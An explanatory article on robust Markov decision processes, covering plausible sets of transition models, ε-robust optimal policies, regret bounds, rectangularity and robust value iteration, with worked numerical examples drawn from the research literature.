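# Robust Markov decision processes: near-optimal policies when the true model is unknown, and which actions they rule out

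## Background: decision processes and sets of plausible models

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions with uncertain outcomes. At each step, a decision maker observes the state of a system, picks an action and collects a reward. The system then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1940s and 1950s for problems such as managing a warehouse's stock. It is now also the standard model in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards how to act.

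The standard theory of Markov decision processes assumes that the transition probabilities are known. A robust Markov decision process instead uses a set of plausible transition probabilities and ranks policies (rules for choosing actions) by their worst-case return, the lowest expected reward that a policy earns over the set. Finding an exactly optimal policy is often infeasible or unnecessary, so much of the theory concerns ε-robust optimal policies, whose worst-case return is within ε of the best that any policy can achieve.

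### Decisions with known probabilities

The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) define an MDP by five parts: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards, and an initial distribution. The transition probability P(s, a, s′) is the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that move. The initial distribution gives the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" refers to the strong assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Work on robust MDPs mostly treats the rewards as known and the transition probabilities as uncertain, so a "model" in this literature usually means a choice of P.

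Rewards arrive as a stream, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, turns the stream into one number. Under policy π and model P the return is

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and E averages over chance. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 one step from now counts as 9 today. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the process shuts down after each step and pays nothing more. The closer γ is to 1, the further ahead the decision maker looks and the longer most algorithms take.

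A history-dependent policy can use all past states and actions, while a stationary policy uses only the current state. Either kind can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each situation, or randomised, with a probability for each action. Grand-Clément points to medicine, where the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments, as a setting in which randomising would be awkward, because someone would have to explain to practitioners why a random number generator picked the treatment. When the model is known, randomising is unnecessary, because a single stationary deterministic policy does at least as well as every other policy, including history-dependent ones, from every starting state. This is not true for some sets of plausible models.

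The value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s under policy π. For a stationary policy it has a closed form, V^π = (I − γL)⁻¹r^π, where I is the identity matrix, L holds the state-to-state probabilities under the policy and r^π its expected one-step rewards. The optimal value V(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s. It leads to the action value

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

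with the sum running over the next states s′. This is what the decision maker can expect from taking a once in s and acting optimally afterwards. The Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the two quantities together:

V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a), for every state s.

The equation for V has exactly one solution, because applying its right-hand side to any two guesses at V shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was. An action a is optimal in state s when Q(s, a) = V(s), and suboptimal when Q(s, a) < V(s).

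Suppose a decision maker makes a single choice, in the start state, among three actions. Safe pays 5 at once and ends the process. Risky pays nothing at first but leads, with probability p, to a state that pays 10, and otherwise to a state that pays 0. The process ends after either state. Poor works the same way with a smaller probability q. If γ = 0.9, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the action values are 5 for Safe, 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4 for Risky and 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 for Poor. Risky is therefore the only optimal action, and the value of the start state is 5.4.

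For a known model, a policy is ε-optimal when its return is within ε of the highest possible return. With ε = 0.5, always choosing Safe qualifies, since it loses only 0.4. A randomised policy that plays Risky with probability 0.9 and Poor with probability 0.1 also qualifies, because it earns 5.04 on average, even though each use of Poor loses 3.6. A small ε therefore limits a policy's average loss but still permits an occasional bad action.

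A policy can be optimal from a given start and still choose bad actions in states it never reaches. In an example from Grand-Clément, the start state leads to one of two junctions, and each junction has one action that leads to a permanent reward and one that leads to a dead end. A policy that goes to the left junction and chooses well there is optimal, regardless of what it would do at the right one. Mixing two optimal policies can therefore produce a bad one. Suppose they go to different junctions, and each would choose the dead end at the junction the other visits. A policy that picks between their actions with equal probability in every state then reaches a dead end with probability one half. Papers therefore distinguish policies that are optimal from a given start from those that are optimal from every state, and the same distinction applies to ε-optimality.

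### From an estimate to a plausible set

In practice, someone has to estimate p. Suppose Risky reached the paying state in six of ten trials. The natural estimate is 0.6, but six successes in ten would also be unsurprising if the true probability were 0.4 or 0.8. A single best estimate like this is called the nominal model. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) describes the usual practice as computing the optimal policy for the estimate and ignoring the error in it. In the example, that means choosing Risky for an expected 5.4. If p is really 0.4, the decision maker can expect only 3.6 and would have done better with Safe.

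Longer processes can magnify much smaller errors, because the effect of a wrong probability accumulates over every future step. Consider a machine that earns a reward of 1 at each step while it works and nothing once it breaks. With γ = 0.99, a machine that never breaks has a value of 100. A 1% chance of breaking at each step reduces the value to about 50. In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) thought this kind of sensitivity limited the use of MDPs for real problems, since estimated probabilities are often far from accurate.

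Wiesemann's talk slides, *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes*, show how much model errors can matter in cart-pole, a standard control task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. A run lasted 32.67 seconds with a good model and 4.68 seconds with a model that contained estimation errors. A robust policy raised this to 15.76 seconds. Robustness also helped with an error unrelated to scarce data. Dividing the positions and speeds into 10,000 states instead of 50,625 cut the run to 2.45 seconds, and a robust policy raised it to 15.77. The robust policies thus recovered a good part of a large loss, but they still lasted less than half as long as the policy with the good model, and one simulated task is thin evidence about others.

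The robust approach replaces the estimate with a plausible set, which contains every model that the decision maker is not prepared to rule out. A simple version takes all models close to the nominal model P̂:

{ P : |P(s, a, s′) − P̂(s, a, s′)| ≤ ρ for all s, a and s′ }

Here ρ is the radius of the set, and every P in the set must consist of proper probabilities. Grand-Clément notes that the radius can differ from one transition to another, depending on how many observations there are of each. The true model, which the policy will face, is unknown but assumed to lie in the set. Every guarantee about it depends on this assumption.

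Most papers call this set of plausible models an uncertainty set or an ambiguity set. Iyengar prefers "ambiguity" because decision analysis uses "uncertainty" for random outcomes whose probabilities are known and "ambiguity" for probabilities that are themselves unknown. Whether Risky succeeds on a given try is uncertain, while the value of p is ambiguous. More tries would narrow down p but would not make the next outcome any less random.

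A plausible set also differs from a probability distribution over models. Silver's 1963 doctoral thesis, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, took the Bayesian approach, in which the analyst puts a prior distribution on the unknown probabilities and updates it as observations come in. An analyst who thought every p between 0.4 and 0.8 equally likely would average them to 0.6 and choose Risky again. The plausible set contains the same values of p but doesn't weight them, so it loses information if the analyst has a well-founded prior. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, objected that the Bayesian method requires the whole prior distribution, which people rarely have in practice.

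With p anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 and q anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, the three-action process becomes a small robust MDP. Risky is worth 9p and Poor 9q, so each now has a range of action values:

| Action | What it does in the start state | Plausible probabilities | Action value (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Pays 5 and ends the process | None needed | 5 |
| Risky | Leads to a state paying 10 with probability p, otherwise to one paying 0 | p from 0.4 to 0.8 | 3.6 to 7.2 |
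| Poor | Leads to a state paying 10 with probability q, otherwise to one paying 0 | q from 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.9 to 2.7 |

A plausible model is any pair (p, q) from these ranges, and the value of p doesn't restrict q. Sets with this independence are called rectangular. In their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) contrast a similar set, defined by intervals, with a set in which the probability for one action must be exactly twice that for another. In the second set, knowing one probability determines the other, so choosing a worst case for one action restricts the worst case for the other.

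Papers often describe the worst case as the move of an opponent, "nature", who picks the model to hurt the decision maker. Nilim and El Ghaoui distinguish two versions of this game. In one, nature picks the transition probabilities once and keeps them, and in the other it may pick new ones at every step. The first version is the natural reading when there is one true model, and it makes it easier to derive a set of plausible models from data, but the second is easier to compute with. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that the two versions have the same optimal value for discounted problems that run forever, given the kind of independence just described. The distinction makes no difference in the three-action process, because the decision maker leaves the start state only once.

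### Origins

Silver complained in 1963 that practically all applications of Markov processes treated their parameters as exactly known. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, gave both a game-theoretic and a Bayesian treatment of the uncertainty. In the game-theoretic treatment, the robust or max-min problem is to find the policy with the best worst case, and the max-max problem is to find the policy with the best best case. For both problems, Satia and Lave adapted policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. They used the two resulting policies to bound the expected return in the Bayesian problem from below and above.

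Later papers described the set of models in other ways. *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (1994) allowed any finite list of linear inequalities for each state and action, which can express both statistical confidence limits and verbal judgements of likelihood. In *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) used upper and lower bounds on each probability and reward. The three-action process above is an example with fixed rewards. The journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, gives an algorithm for finding the narrowest interval that contains a policy's value in every model of the set. For the policy that always picks Risky, this interval is 3.6 to 7.2 in the start state.

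The subject took its present form in two journal articles, by Iyengar (2005) and by Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005). Iyengar objected that Satia and Lave and others gave no method for constructing the set of plausible models, and that their robust problems took at least ten times as much computation to solve as an ordinary MDP. Both articles use sets derived from standard statistical confidence regions, and a version of the Bellman equation that uses the worst plausible transition at each step. For such sets, the robust problem takes little extra computation. Nilim and El Ghaoui minimise costs, so their worst case is the highest expected cost.

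Iyengar's work overlapped with that of Nilim and El Ghaoui, whom he credited with obtaining the computational results first. He also objected that they had stated the robust recursion in their 2002 report without proving that it yields the robust value, the best worst-case return available from each state. Nilim and El Ghaoui's conference paper refers to a longer 2004 report for its proofs. Iyengar's own proof depends on rectangularity, a condition he took from the economists Epstein and Schneider, and he warned that it does not suit every problem. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) later derived a confidence region from an observed history of the process, so that the worst-case guarantee holds for the true model with a stated probability.

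## What ε-robust optimality means and what it guarantees

### Definitions

Write U for the plausible set. In symbols, the worst-case return of a policy π and the robust value are

R_min(π) = min over P in U of R(π, P)

V_rob = max over π of R_min(π)

A policy is ε-robust optimal when R_min(π) ≥ V_rob − ε, and robust optimal when this holds with ε = 0.

In the three-action process, the worst-case returns are 5 for Safe, 3.6 for Risky and 0.9 for Poor. All three occur in the same model, so the worst-case return of a mixture is their weighted average and cannot exceed 5. The robust value is therefore 5, and always choosing Safe is robust optimal. A policy that plays Risky with probability x and Safe otherwise has a worst-case return of 5 − 1.4x. For ε = 0.5, this policy is ε-robust optimal if x is below about 0.36. A mixture of Safe and Poor is also ε-robust optimal if it plays Poor with probability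 below about 0.12.

The tolerance ε is an amount of return, so how strict it is depends on the scale of the rewards and on the discount factor γ. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). An ε of 1 is then a tenth of the range when γ = 0.9 and a hundredth when γ = 0.99.

Grand-Clément proves that a robust optimal policy exists for every plausible set, but its action probabilities can be irrational. In one example with two states, two actions and rational data, every robust optimal stationary policy chooses one action with probability √3 − 1, about 0.732. Rounding this probability to 0.73 lowers the worst-case return by only about 0.001.

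For some uncertainty sets, a robust optimal policy also has to depend on the whole history. An ε-robust optimal policy only has to do so for a limited number of steps, because later rewards are heavily discounted. With rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first H steps is worth at most γ^H/(1 − γ). Once H is large enough to make this at most ε, a policy can copy a robust optimal one for H steps and then do anything. For ε = 0.1, H = 44 is enough when γ = 0.9, and H = 688 when γ = 0.99. The definition therefore doesn't rule out any single action taken late in the process, even the worst one available.

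The same is true of states that the process seldom reaches. Suppose we add a start state from which the process moves in one step to the three-action choice with probability 0.1, and otherwise ends. Choosing Risky lowers the worst-case return by 1.4 measured from the state where the choice arises, but only by 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.4, or about 0.13, measured from the start. A stricter definition rules this out by requiring the policy's worst-case return to be within ε of the robust value from every state. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2022) uses this definition and calls such a policy an ε-optimal robust policy. The paper considers only deterministic policies, which does not lower the robust value for the rectangular sets it studies.

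The stricter definition makes sense only if a single policy can do well from every state. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) relies on the fact that such a policy exists when the uncertainty is independent from state to state. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) proves that one also exists for some uncertainty sets in which the transitions of different states are related, and *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020) applies that result to moving hospital patients into intensive care. For other sets, no policy is robust optimal from every starting distribution.

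### The guarantee in the true model

Suppose the true model P₀ lies in the plausible set. Then every ε-robust optimal policy satisfies

R(π, P₀) ≥ R_min(π) ≥ V_rob − ε.

The first inequality holds because the lowest return over the set cannot exceed the return in any of its models. The second holds by definition. The argument doesn't require a rectangular set or knowledge of which model is true.

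When a policy's own worst-case return is known, it is a better guarantee to quote than V_rob − ε, since it is at least as high. A policy that plays Risky with probability 0.2 and Safe otherwise has a worst-case return of 4.72, while the definition with ε = 0.5 guarantees only 4.5. If p is really 0.6, the policy's expected return is 5.08. These returns are all averages over chance, and a single run with p = 0.6 ends with nothing 8% of the time.

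When the plausible set comes from data, the set itself is random, and so are the robust value and the policy that someone computes from it. If the set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, then

Pr[ R(π, P₀) ≥ V_rob − ε ] ≥ Pr[ P₀ is in U ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Grand-Clément sets the version with ε = 0 as an exercise. The same data can be used both to build the set and to choose the policy, even though a policy chosen for its high estimated return usually earns less than estimated. Whenever the set contains P₀, the bound R(π, P₀) ≥ R_min(π) holds for all policies at once, so it also holds for the one chosen afterwards. The probability 1 − δ describes how often the procedure succeeds over repeated datasets. The policy can also meet the bound when the set doesn't contain the true model. For example, if p is 0.3, Safe still returns 5.

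This δ is easy to confuse with the probability that a learning algorithm succeeds. Panaganti and Kalathil prove that their algorithm, given enough samples from a simulator, returns an ε-optimal robust policy with high probability. They assume that the real system lies in the set around the simulator's model. If both the learning and this assumption can fail, the probability that at least one does is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities. For example, if the learning succeeds with probability 0.95 and the set contains the true model with probability 0.95, the guarantee holds with probability at least 0.90.

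A true model slightly outside the set weakens the guarantee gradually. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the state and action. Suppose also that some model in the set differs from the true one, at each state-action pair, by at most τ in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Shifting a probability of τ changes the expected value of the next state by at most τ/(1 − γ), because no two states differ in value by more than 1/(1 − γ). The shift can recur at every step, and the discounted sum of its effects is at most γτ/(1 − γ)². The true return is therefore at least

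V_rob − ε − γτ/(1 − γ)².

With τ = 0.01, the last term is 0.9 on a scale of 10 when γ = 0.9, but 99 on a scale of 100 when γ = 0.99, which makes the bound useless.

### Regret in the true model

The guarantee gives a lower bound on the policy's return, but it doesn't limit the policy's regret in the true model, which is the optimal return in that model minus the return the policy earns there. Safe is robust optimal with ε = 0, but if p = 0.8 it earns 5 where Risky would earn 7.2, a regret of 2.2. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a low worst-case return can mean either that the policy is bad or that some model is hard for every policy. Regret removes the second possibility by comparing policies within the same model.

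If the uncertainty is independent across state-action pairs, ε limits regret in the models with the lowest optimal return. Under this condition, the robust value V_rob equals that lowest optimal return, a duality result of Nilim and El Ghaoui. In a model that attains this minimum, the best possible return is V_rob and an ε-robust optimal policy earns at least V_rob − ε, so its regret is at most ε. In the three-action process, this covers every model with p up to 5/9, where Safe is still the best choice. In models where the optimal return is higher than V_rob, regret can exceed ε.

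A bound for the other models has to account for how much returns vary across the set. Take each policy's highest return in any model minus its lowest, and let w be the largest such spread for any single policy. Let P be any model in the set and π_P an optimal policy for it. Then

R(π_P, P) ≤ R_min(π_P) + w ≤ V_rob + w ≤ R_min(π) + ε + w ≤ R(π, P) + ε + w.

The first step follows from the definition of w, the second holds because no policy's worst-case return exceeds the robust value, and the third follows from the ε-robust optimality of π. Subtracting R(π, P) from both ends shows that the regret is at most ε + w.

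In the example, Risky has the largest spread, from 3.6 to 7.2, so w = 3.6. The bound on Safe's regret is therefore 3.6, while its largest regret is 2.2. A change to the example shows that no smaller bound in terms of ε and w holds in general. If Safe paid 3.6 − ε instead of 5, Risky would be robust optimal, with a worst-case return of 3.6, and Safe would be ε-robust optimal. At p = 0.8, Safe's regret would be 3.6 + ε, which equals w + ε.

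Computing V_best, the highest return that any policy earns in any model, gives a tighter bound on regret. This is Satia and Lave's max-max problem. The optimal return in the true model is at most V_best and the policy earns at least V_rob − ε, so the regret is at most V_best − V_rob + ε. This bound never exceeds ε + w, and for Safe it gives the exact value, 7.2 − 5 = 2.2.

Either bound can be large even when the plausible set looks small. For the machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks, w is about 50 at γ = 0.99 if the plausible set allows any breaking probability from 0 to 1%, so even a tiny ε guarantees very little about regret.

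### Near-optimality in every model

A stronger requirement is that the policy be within ε of optimal in every model of the set. This implies ε-robust optimality. A robust optimal policy has a return of at least V_rob in every model, so the optimal return in each model is also at least V_rob, and a policy within ε of that optimum has a return of at least V_rob − ε. The converse is false, since Safe is ε-robust optimal but is not within ε of optimal in every model.

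The smallest ε for which such a policy exists is the minimax regret, the lowest maximum regret that any policy achieves over the set. In the example, a policy that plays Risky with probability x and Safe otherwise has its maximum regret at one end of the range of p. At p = 0.4, Risky earns 1.4 less than Safe, so the regret is 1.4x. At p = 0.8, Safe earns 2.2 less than Risky, so the regret is 2.2(1 − x). The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 2.2/3.6, or about 0.61, where the regret is 2.2 × 1.4/3.6, or about 0.86. Playing Poor would only increase the maximum regret. For any ε below this minimax regret, no policy is within ε of optimal in every model, although Safe is ε-robust optimal for every ε.

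| Probability of Risky (otherwise Safe) | Worst-case return | Shortfall from robust value | Regret if p = 0.4 | Regret if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 4.72 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.76 |
| 0.61 | 4.14 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |

The two criteria favour the same policies when every model has the same optimal return, since regret is then a constant minus the return. An example from Engelen and colleagues, in which an actuator has an unknown slip p between 0 and 1, nearly meets this condition. The controller picks a calibration c from the multiples of 1/8 from 0 to 1, and succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². For every slip, some calibration succeeds more than 99% of the time. The middle setting, c = 1/2, has both the highest worst-case success probability, 0.75, and the smallest worst-case regret, 0.25. In the three-action process, the optimal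 return ranges from 5 to 7.2 across models, and the two criteria favour different policies.

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, give a sense of how often no policy is near-optimal in every model. They searched for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret on 13 test problems, each with 5 to 20 candidate models. They found a provably best policy for nine of the problems, always with regret above zero. On the other four, their lower bounds were within about 20% of the best regret found, so the minimax regret must be above zero there too. These results apply to deterministic policies without memory, and randomised ones might do better, as in the example above. Adding candidate models can never reduce the minimax regret.

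A policy that is near-optimal in every model is also hard to compute. Lutz and colleagues prove that finding the best single policy is NP-hard by translating 3-SAT into a list of models. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause of a formula. Each variable becomes a state with two actions, which set it to true or false. Each clause becomes a model that gives a reward of 1 if the policy's choices satisfy that clause. A policy with zero regret in every model is then an assignment that satisfies the whole formula.

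In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) present an algorithm for rectangular sets that they describe as efficient and exact. They trace the criterion to 2009 papers by Regan and Boutilier and by Xu and Mannor, and they say that deterministic policies suffice when the uncertainty is independent across state-action pairs. The three-action process is a counterexample to that claim. Their algorithm solves a game in which nature chooses the model after the decision maker chooses the action. In that game the regret is 2.2 for Safe and 1.4 for Risky, so the solution is always to play Risky. But a single true model cannot depend on the action, and the mixture's regret against such a model is only 0.86. Engelen and colleagues have since proved that computing the minimax regret is NP-hard even for rectangular sets,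 which makes an efficient exact algorithm unlikely.

Even checking the regret of one given policy is hard for rectangular sets, whereas its worst-case return can be computed in polynomial time. Engelen and colleagues give an example with two policies that use the same uncertain transition, whose probability x may be anything from 0 to 1. One policy returns (1 − x)/(1 − x/4) and the other returns 1 − x. Both do worst at x = 1, so checking the extreme models is enough to find their worst-case returns. But the difference between their returns is zero at both extremes and largest at x = 4 − 2√3, about 0.54, where it reaches 0.07. A search for the largest regret therefore has to include models inside the set as well as those at its corners.

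### How badly the nominal model's policy can do

If the plausible set contains the nominal model, the policy that is optimal for that model has a return of at least V_rob under it, and its return under any other model in the set is at most w lower. The policy is therefore w-robust optimal, but this guarantee is useful only when w is small. In the three-action process with a nominal p of 0.6, the policy is to always play Risky, and its worst-case return is 1.4 below the robust value.

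Panaganti and Kalathil construct a case in which the gap grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the same order as the largest possible return. Moving right from the first of two states gives a reward of −100γ/99 and leads to the second, where moving right again gives a reward of 1. In the nominal model, the process then stays in the second state and continues to receive 1 per step. In the only other plausible model, it goes back to the first state, so that negative reward recurs every two steps. Always moving right is optimal in the nominal model, but in the other model its return from the first state is −γ/(99(1 − γ²)). A policy that never moves right from the first state gets 0 in both models, which is the robust value. The gap is therefore at least γ/(198(1 − γ)).

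Panaganti and Kalathil conclude that the nominal policy can be as bad as an arbitrary one "in an order sense", but the constant is very small. The gap is about 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.5 on a scale of 100 at γ = 0.99. In the second case, the robust policy gives up a return of 98 if the nominal model is right. Few people would accept that tradeoff. The case for the robust policy is stronger with different rewards. If moving right gives a reward of −1 in the first state and 0.5 in the second, then at γ = 0.99 the nominal policy's return is 48.5 in the nominal model and about −25 in the other, while the robust value is still 0.

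Their experiments use less artificial problems. In one, a gambler bets on coin flips until the balance reaches $100 or zero. They computed policies for a nominal coin that lands heads 60% of the time, then tested them on less favourable coins, with 1,000 trials per setting. The ordinary policy's success rate fell steeply as the coin got worse, while the robust policy's fell less.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) claim in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* that the nominal policy can do worse than choosing actions at random. In their example, a single choice leads to either a good state, worth 1 in total, or a bad one, worth −1. The first action reaches the good state with a nominal probability above one half, say 0.6, and the second with probability 0.5, so the nominal policy always takes the first. If the first action's true probability could be as low as 0.4, the nominal policy's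 worst-case return is −0.2, compared with −0.1 for a fair coin toss between the actions and 0 for always taking the second.

The example depends on treating the second action's probability as exactly known. Dong and colleagues define their plausible sets with the same radius for every action, so the second action's probability could fall from 0.5 to 0.3. Its worst-case return would then be −0.4, compared with −0.3 for random choice. The nominal policy's would still be −0.2, making it robust optimal. The nominal policy fails here only if the action it chooses is more uncertain than the other, as Risky is compared with Safe.

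## Computing an ε-robust optimal policy and certifying it

In the three-action process, we can find the robust value by comparing three numbers, but larger problems need an algorithm. Ten states with three actions each allow 59,049 deterministic policies, and for each policy, nature can choose from infinitely many models. Rectangularity makes the problem manageable by splitting nature's choice of a model into many small, separate choices.

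### Rectangular sets

A plausible set is rectangular by state-action pair, or (s, a)-rectangular, if it has a separate set U(s, a) of next-state distributions for each state s and action a, and every combination of choices from these sets is a plausible model. It is rectangular by state, or s-rectangular, if it has a separate set U(s) for each state, where one choice from U(s) determines the transitions of all the actions in s together. Every (s, a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, but a set that is only s-rectangular can link the transitions of different actions in the same state.

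*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) illustrates the difference by writing unknown probabilities as variables on a transition diagram. If a variable appears under two actions of the same state, the set can still be rectangular by state. If it appears in two different states, the set has neither property.

Under either property, nature can choose the worst transitions one state at a time. Once the decision maker commits to a stationary policy, nature faces its own MDP, which Grand-Clément calls the adversarial MDP. Nature's actions in state s are the elements of U(s), and its rewards are the decision maker's losses. Like any MDP, the adversarial MDP has a stationary policy that is best for nature from every state, so a single model is worst for the decision maker from every state.

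This argument fails when states share a parameter. Suppose a high value of an unknown probability y is bad for the decision maker in one state and good in another. Minimising over y separately in each state would use a high y in the first and a low y in the second. No model in the set has both values, so the computed worst case would be too low.

### The robust Bellman operator

For a set that is rectangular by state-action pair, the robust Bellman operator T turns a guess v at the robust value into a new guess:

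(Tv)(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ]

The sum runs over the next states s′. The only change from the ordinary Bellman equation is the minimum over p. The robust value is the function that T leaves unchanged, so V_rob(s) = (TV_rob)(s) in every state.

For a set that is only rectangular by state, the maximum runs over probabilities π(s, a) of choosing each action, and nature picks the transitions of all the actions together:

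(Tv)(s) = max over π(s) of min over P in U(s) of Σ π(s, a) P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ]

Here the sum runs over both a and s′. This is harder to compute because nature's best reply depends on how the decision maker mixes the actions.

Both versions bring any two guesses closer together, as the ordinary Bellman update does. This property is called contraction. Suppose v and w differ by at most d in every state. For any fixed action and transition, the two sums then differ by at most γd, because the probabilities average the differences and γ scales them down. Taking the minimum over transitions cannot widen this difference, because if one function is at most γd above another everywhere, its minimum is at most γd above the other's minimum. The same holds for the maximum over actions, so Tv and Tw differ by at most γd. T therefore has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates approach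 it from any starting guess.

Grand-Clément's proof of this doesn't use rectangularity. That assumption is needed only to show that the fixed point equals the best worst-case return. A program can therefore converge when the uncertainty set has shared parameters and still produce the wrong number.

### Finding the worst transition in an interval set

Each update minimises over p for every state and action. When the plausible set gives a lower and an upper bound for each probability, a short procedure solves each minimisation exactly. Suppose an action can lead to three next states, Bad, Fair and Good, for which r + γv is 0, 5 and 10.

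1. Give each next state its lower bound. With lower bounds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, this uses up 0.6 of the probability and leaves 0.4.
2. Sort the next states from the worst value of r + γv to the best.
3. Raise the worst state to its upper bound, then the next worst, until no probability is left.

| Next state | r + γv | Lower bound | Upper bound | Added in step 3 | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
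| Bad | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Fair | 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Good | 10 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

The worst-case value of the action is 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.5. Filling the states in the opposite order gives the best-case value, 8.

The resulting distribution has the lowest expected value the bounds allow. In any other distribution within the bounds, some worse state is below its upper bound while some better state is above its lower bound. Moving probability from the better state to the worse one reduces the expected value, or leaves it unchanged if the two states have equal value. The procedure only requires that the lower bounds sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1. Sorting is the slowest step, so the running time for n next states grows as n log n.

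The order depends on the current guess v, so the program has to sort again in every round. If a later update raises the estimate for Bad above the estimate for Fair, Fair fills up first and the worst transition changes.

*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivalent method for L∞ sets, the sets introduced earlier with a radius ρ around a nominal model. It starts from the nominal distribution and moves probability from the best next states to the worst, changing each state's probability by at most ρ. (The paper minimises costs, so its version moves probability towards high values.) With nominal probabilities of 0.2 for Bad, 0.3 for Fair and 0.5 for Good, and ρ = 0.1, the method moves 0.1 from Good to Bad and leaves Fair alone. The expected value falls from 6.5 to 5.5.

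### Deterministic and randomised policies

If the uncertainty set is rectangular by state-action pair, some stationary deterministic policy is robust optimal from every state. The worst case is taken separately for each action, so a mixture of actions is worth the weighted average of their worst-case values, which cannot exceed the highest of those values. The result holds even if U(s, a) is a finite set of distributions.

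Randomising can improve the worst-case return when the plausible set links the actions within a state. Suppose Left and Right each lead to a state with reward 10 if they succeed and to one with reward 0 otherwise. Their estimated success probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, and the plausible set allows the two together to fall short of these estimates by at most 0.2. With γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 for always choosing Left and 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 for always choosing Right. Choosing between them with a fair coin has an estimated success probability of 0.55. Because the two actions share the shortfall of 0.2 and each is chosen half the time, this probability can fall only to 0.45, which gives a higher worst-case return of 9 × 0.45 = 4.05.

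If an analyst ignored the link and allowed each action its own shortfall of 0.2, Left would be robust optimal with a worst-case return of 3.6. This guarantee would be valid but lower than necessary. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) give this as a reason to prefer sets that are rectangular by state, and say the resulting policies typically perform better, for example when the set comes from data.

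Grand-Clément shows that a randomised policy needs to mix at most dim U(s) + 1 actions in state s, where dim U(s) is the number of directions in which the transitions from s can vary. If all the uncertainty in a state comes from one unknown parameter, two actions are enough.

In the example, lowering both success probabilities to 0.45 minimises both the coin toss's return and the best return any policy can achieve. Every policy is then worth 4.05, so an ordinary MDP solver given this model could output "always Right", whose worst-case return is only 2.7. Finding the worst model and solving it as an ordinary MDP is therefore not a safe method for sets that are only rectangular by state.

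Stationary policies suffice for such sets if each U(s) is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its elements. Without convexity, a policy may need to depend on the past. Suppose the decision maker faces the same choice repeatedly, and either Left always succeeds and Right always fails, or the reverse. One attempt reveals which is true, and a policy that uses the result can succeed every time afterwards. A stationary policy can guarantee success only half the time. If the set also contains all averages of the two models, it includes one in which both actions succeed half the time, so memory no longer helps.

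### Robust value iteration

Robust value iteration starts from any guess v₀ and applies T repeatedly. Because T is a contraction, the error after t rounds is at most γᵗ times the initial error. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 10 and γ = 0.9, returns lie between 0 and 100, so a starting guess of zero is off by at most 100. Since 0.9⁶⁶ is just below 0.001, 66 rounds reduce the error to less than 0.1.

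The decision maker needs a policy as well as an estimate. The greedy policy for v picks, in each state, the action or mixture that attains the maximum in Tv. Its loss can be larger than the error in v, because it can exploit errors in v at every step. If v is within η of the robust value in every state, the greedy policy is ε-robust optimal in every state with

ε = 2γη / (1 − γ).

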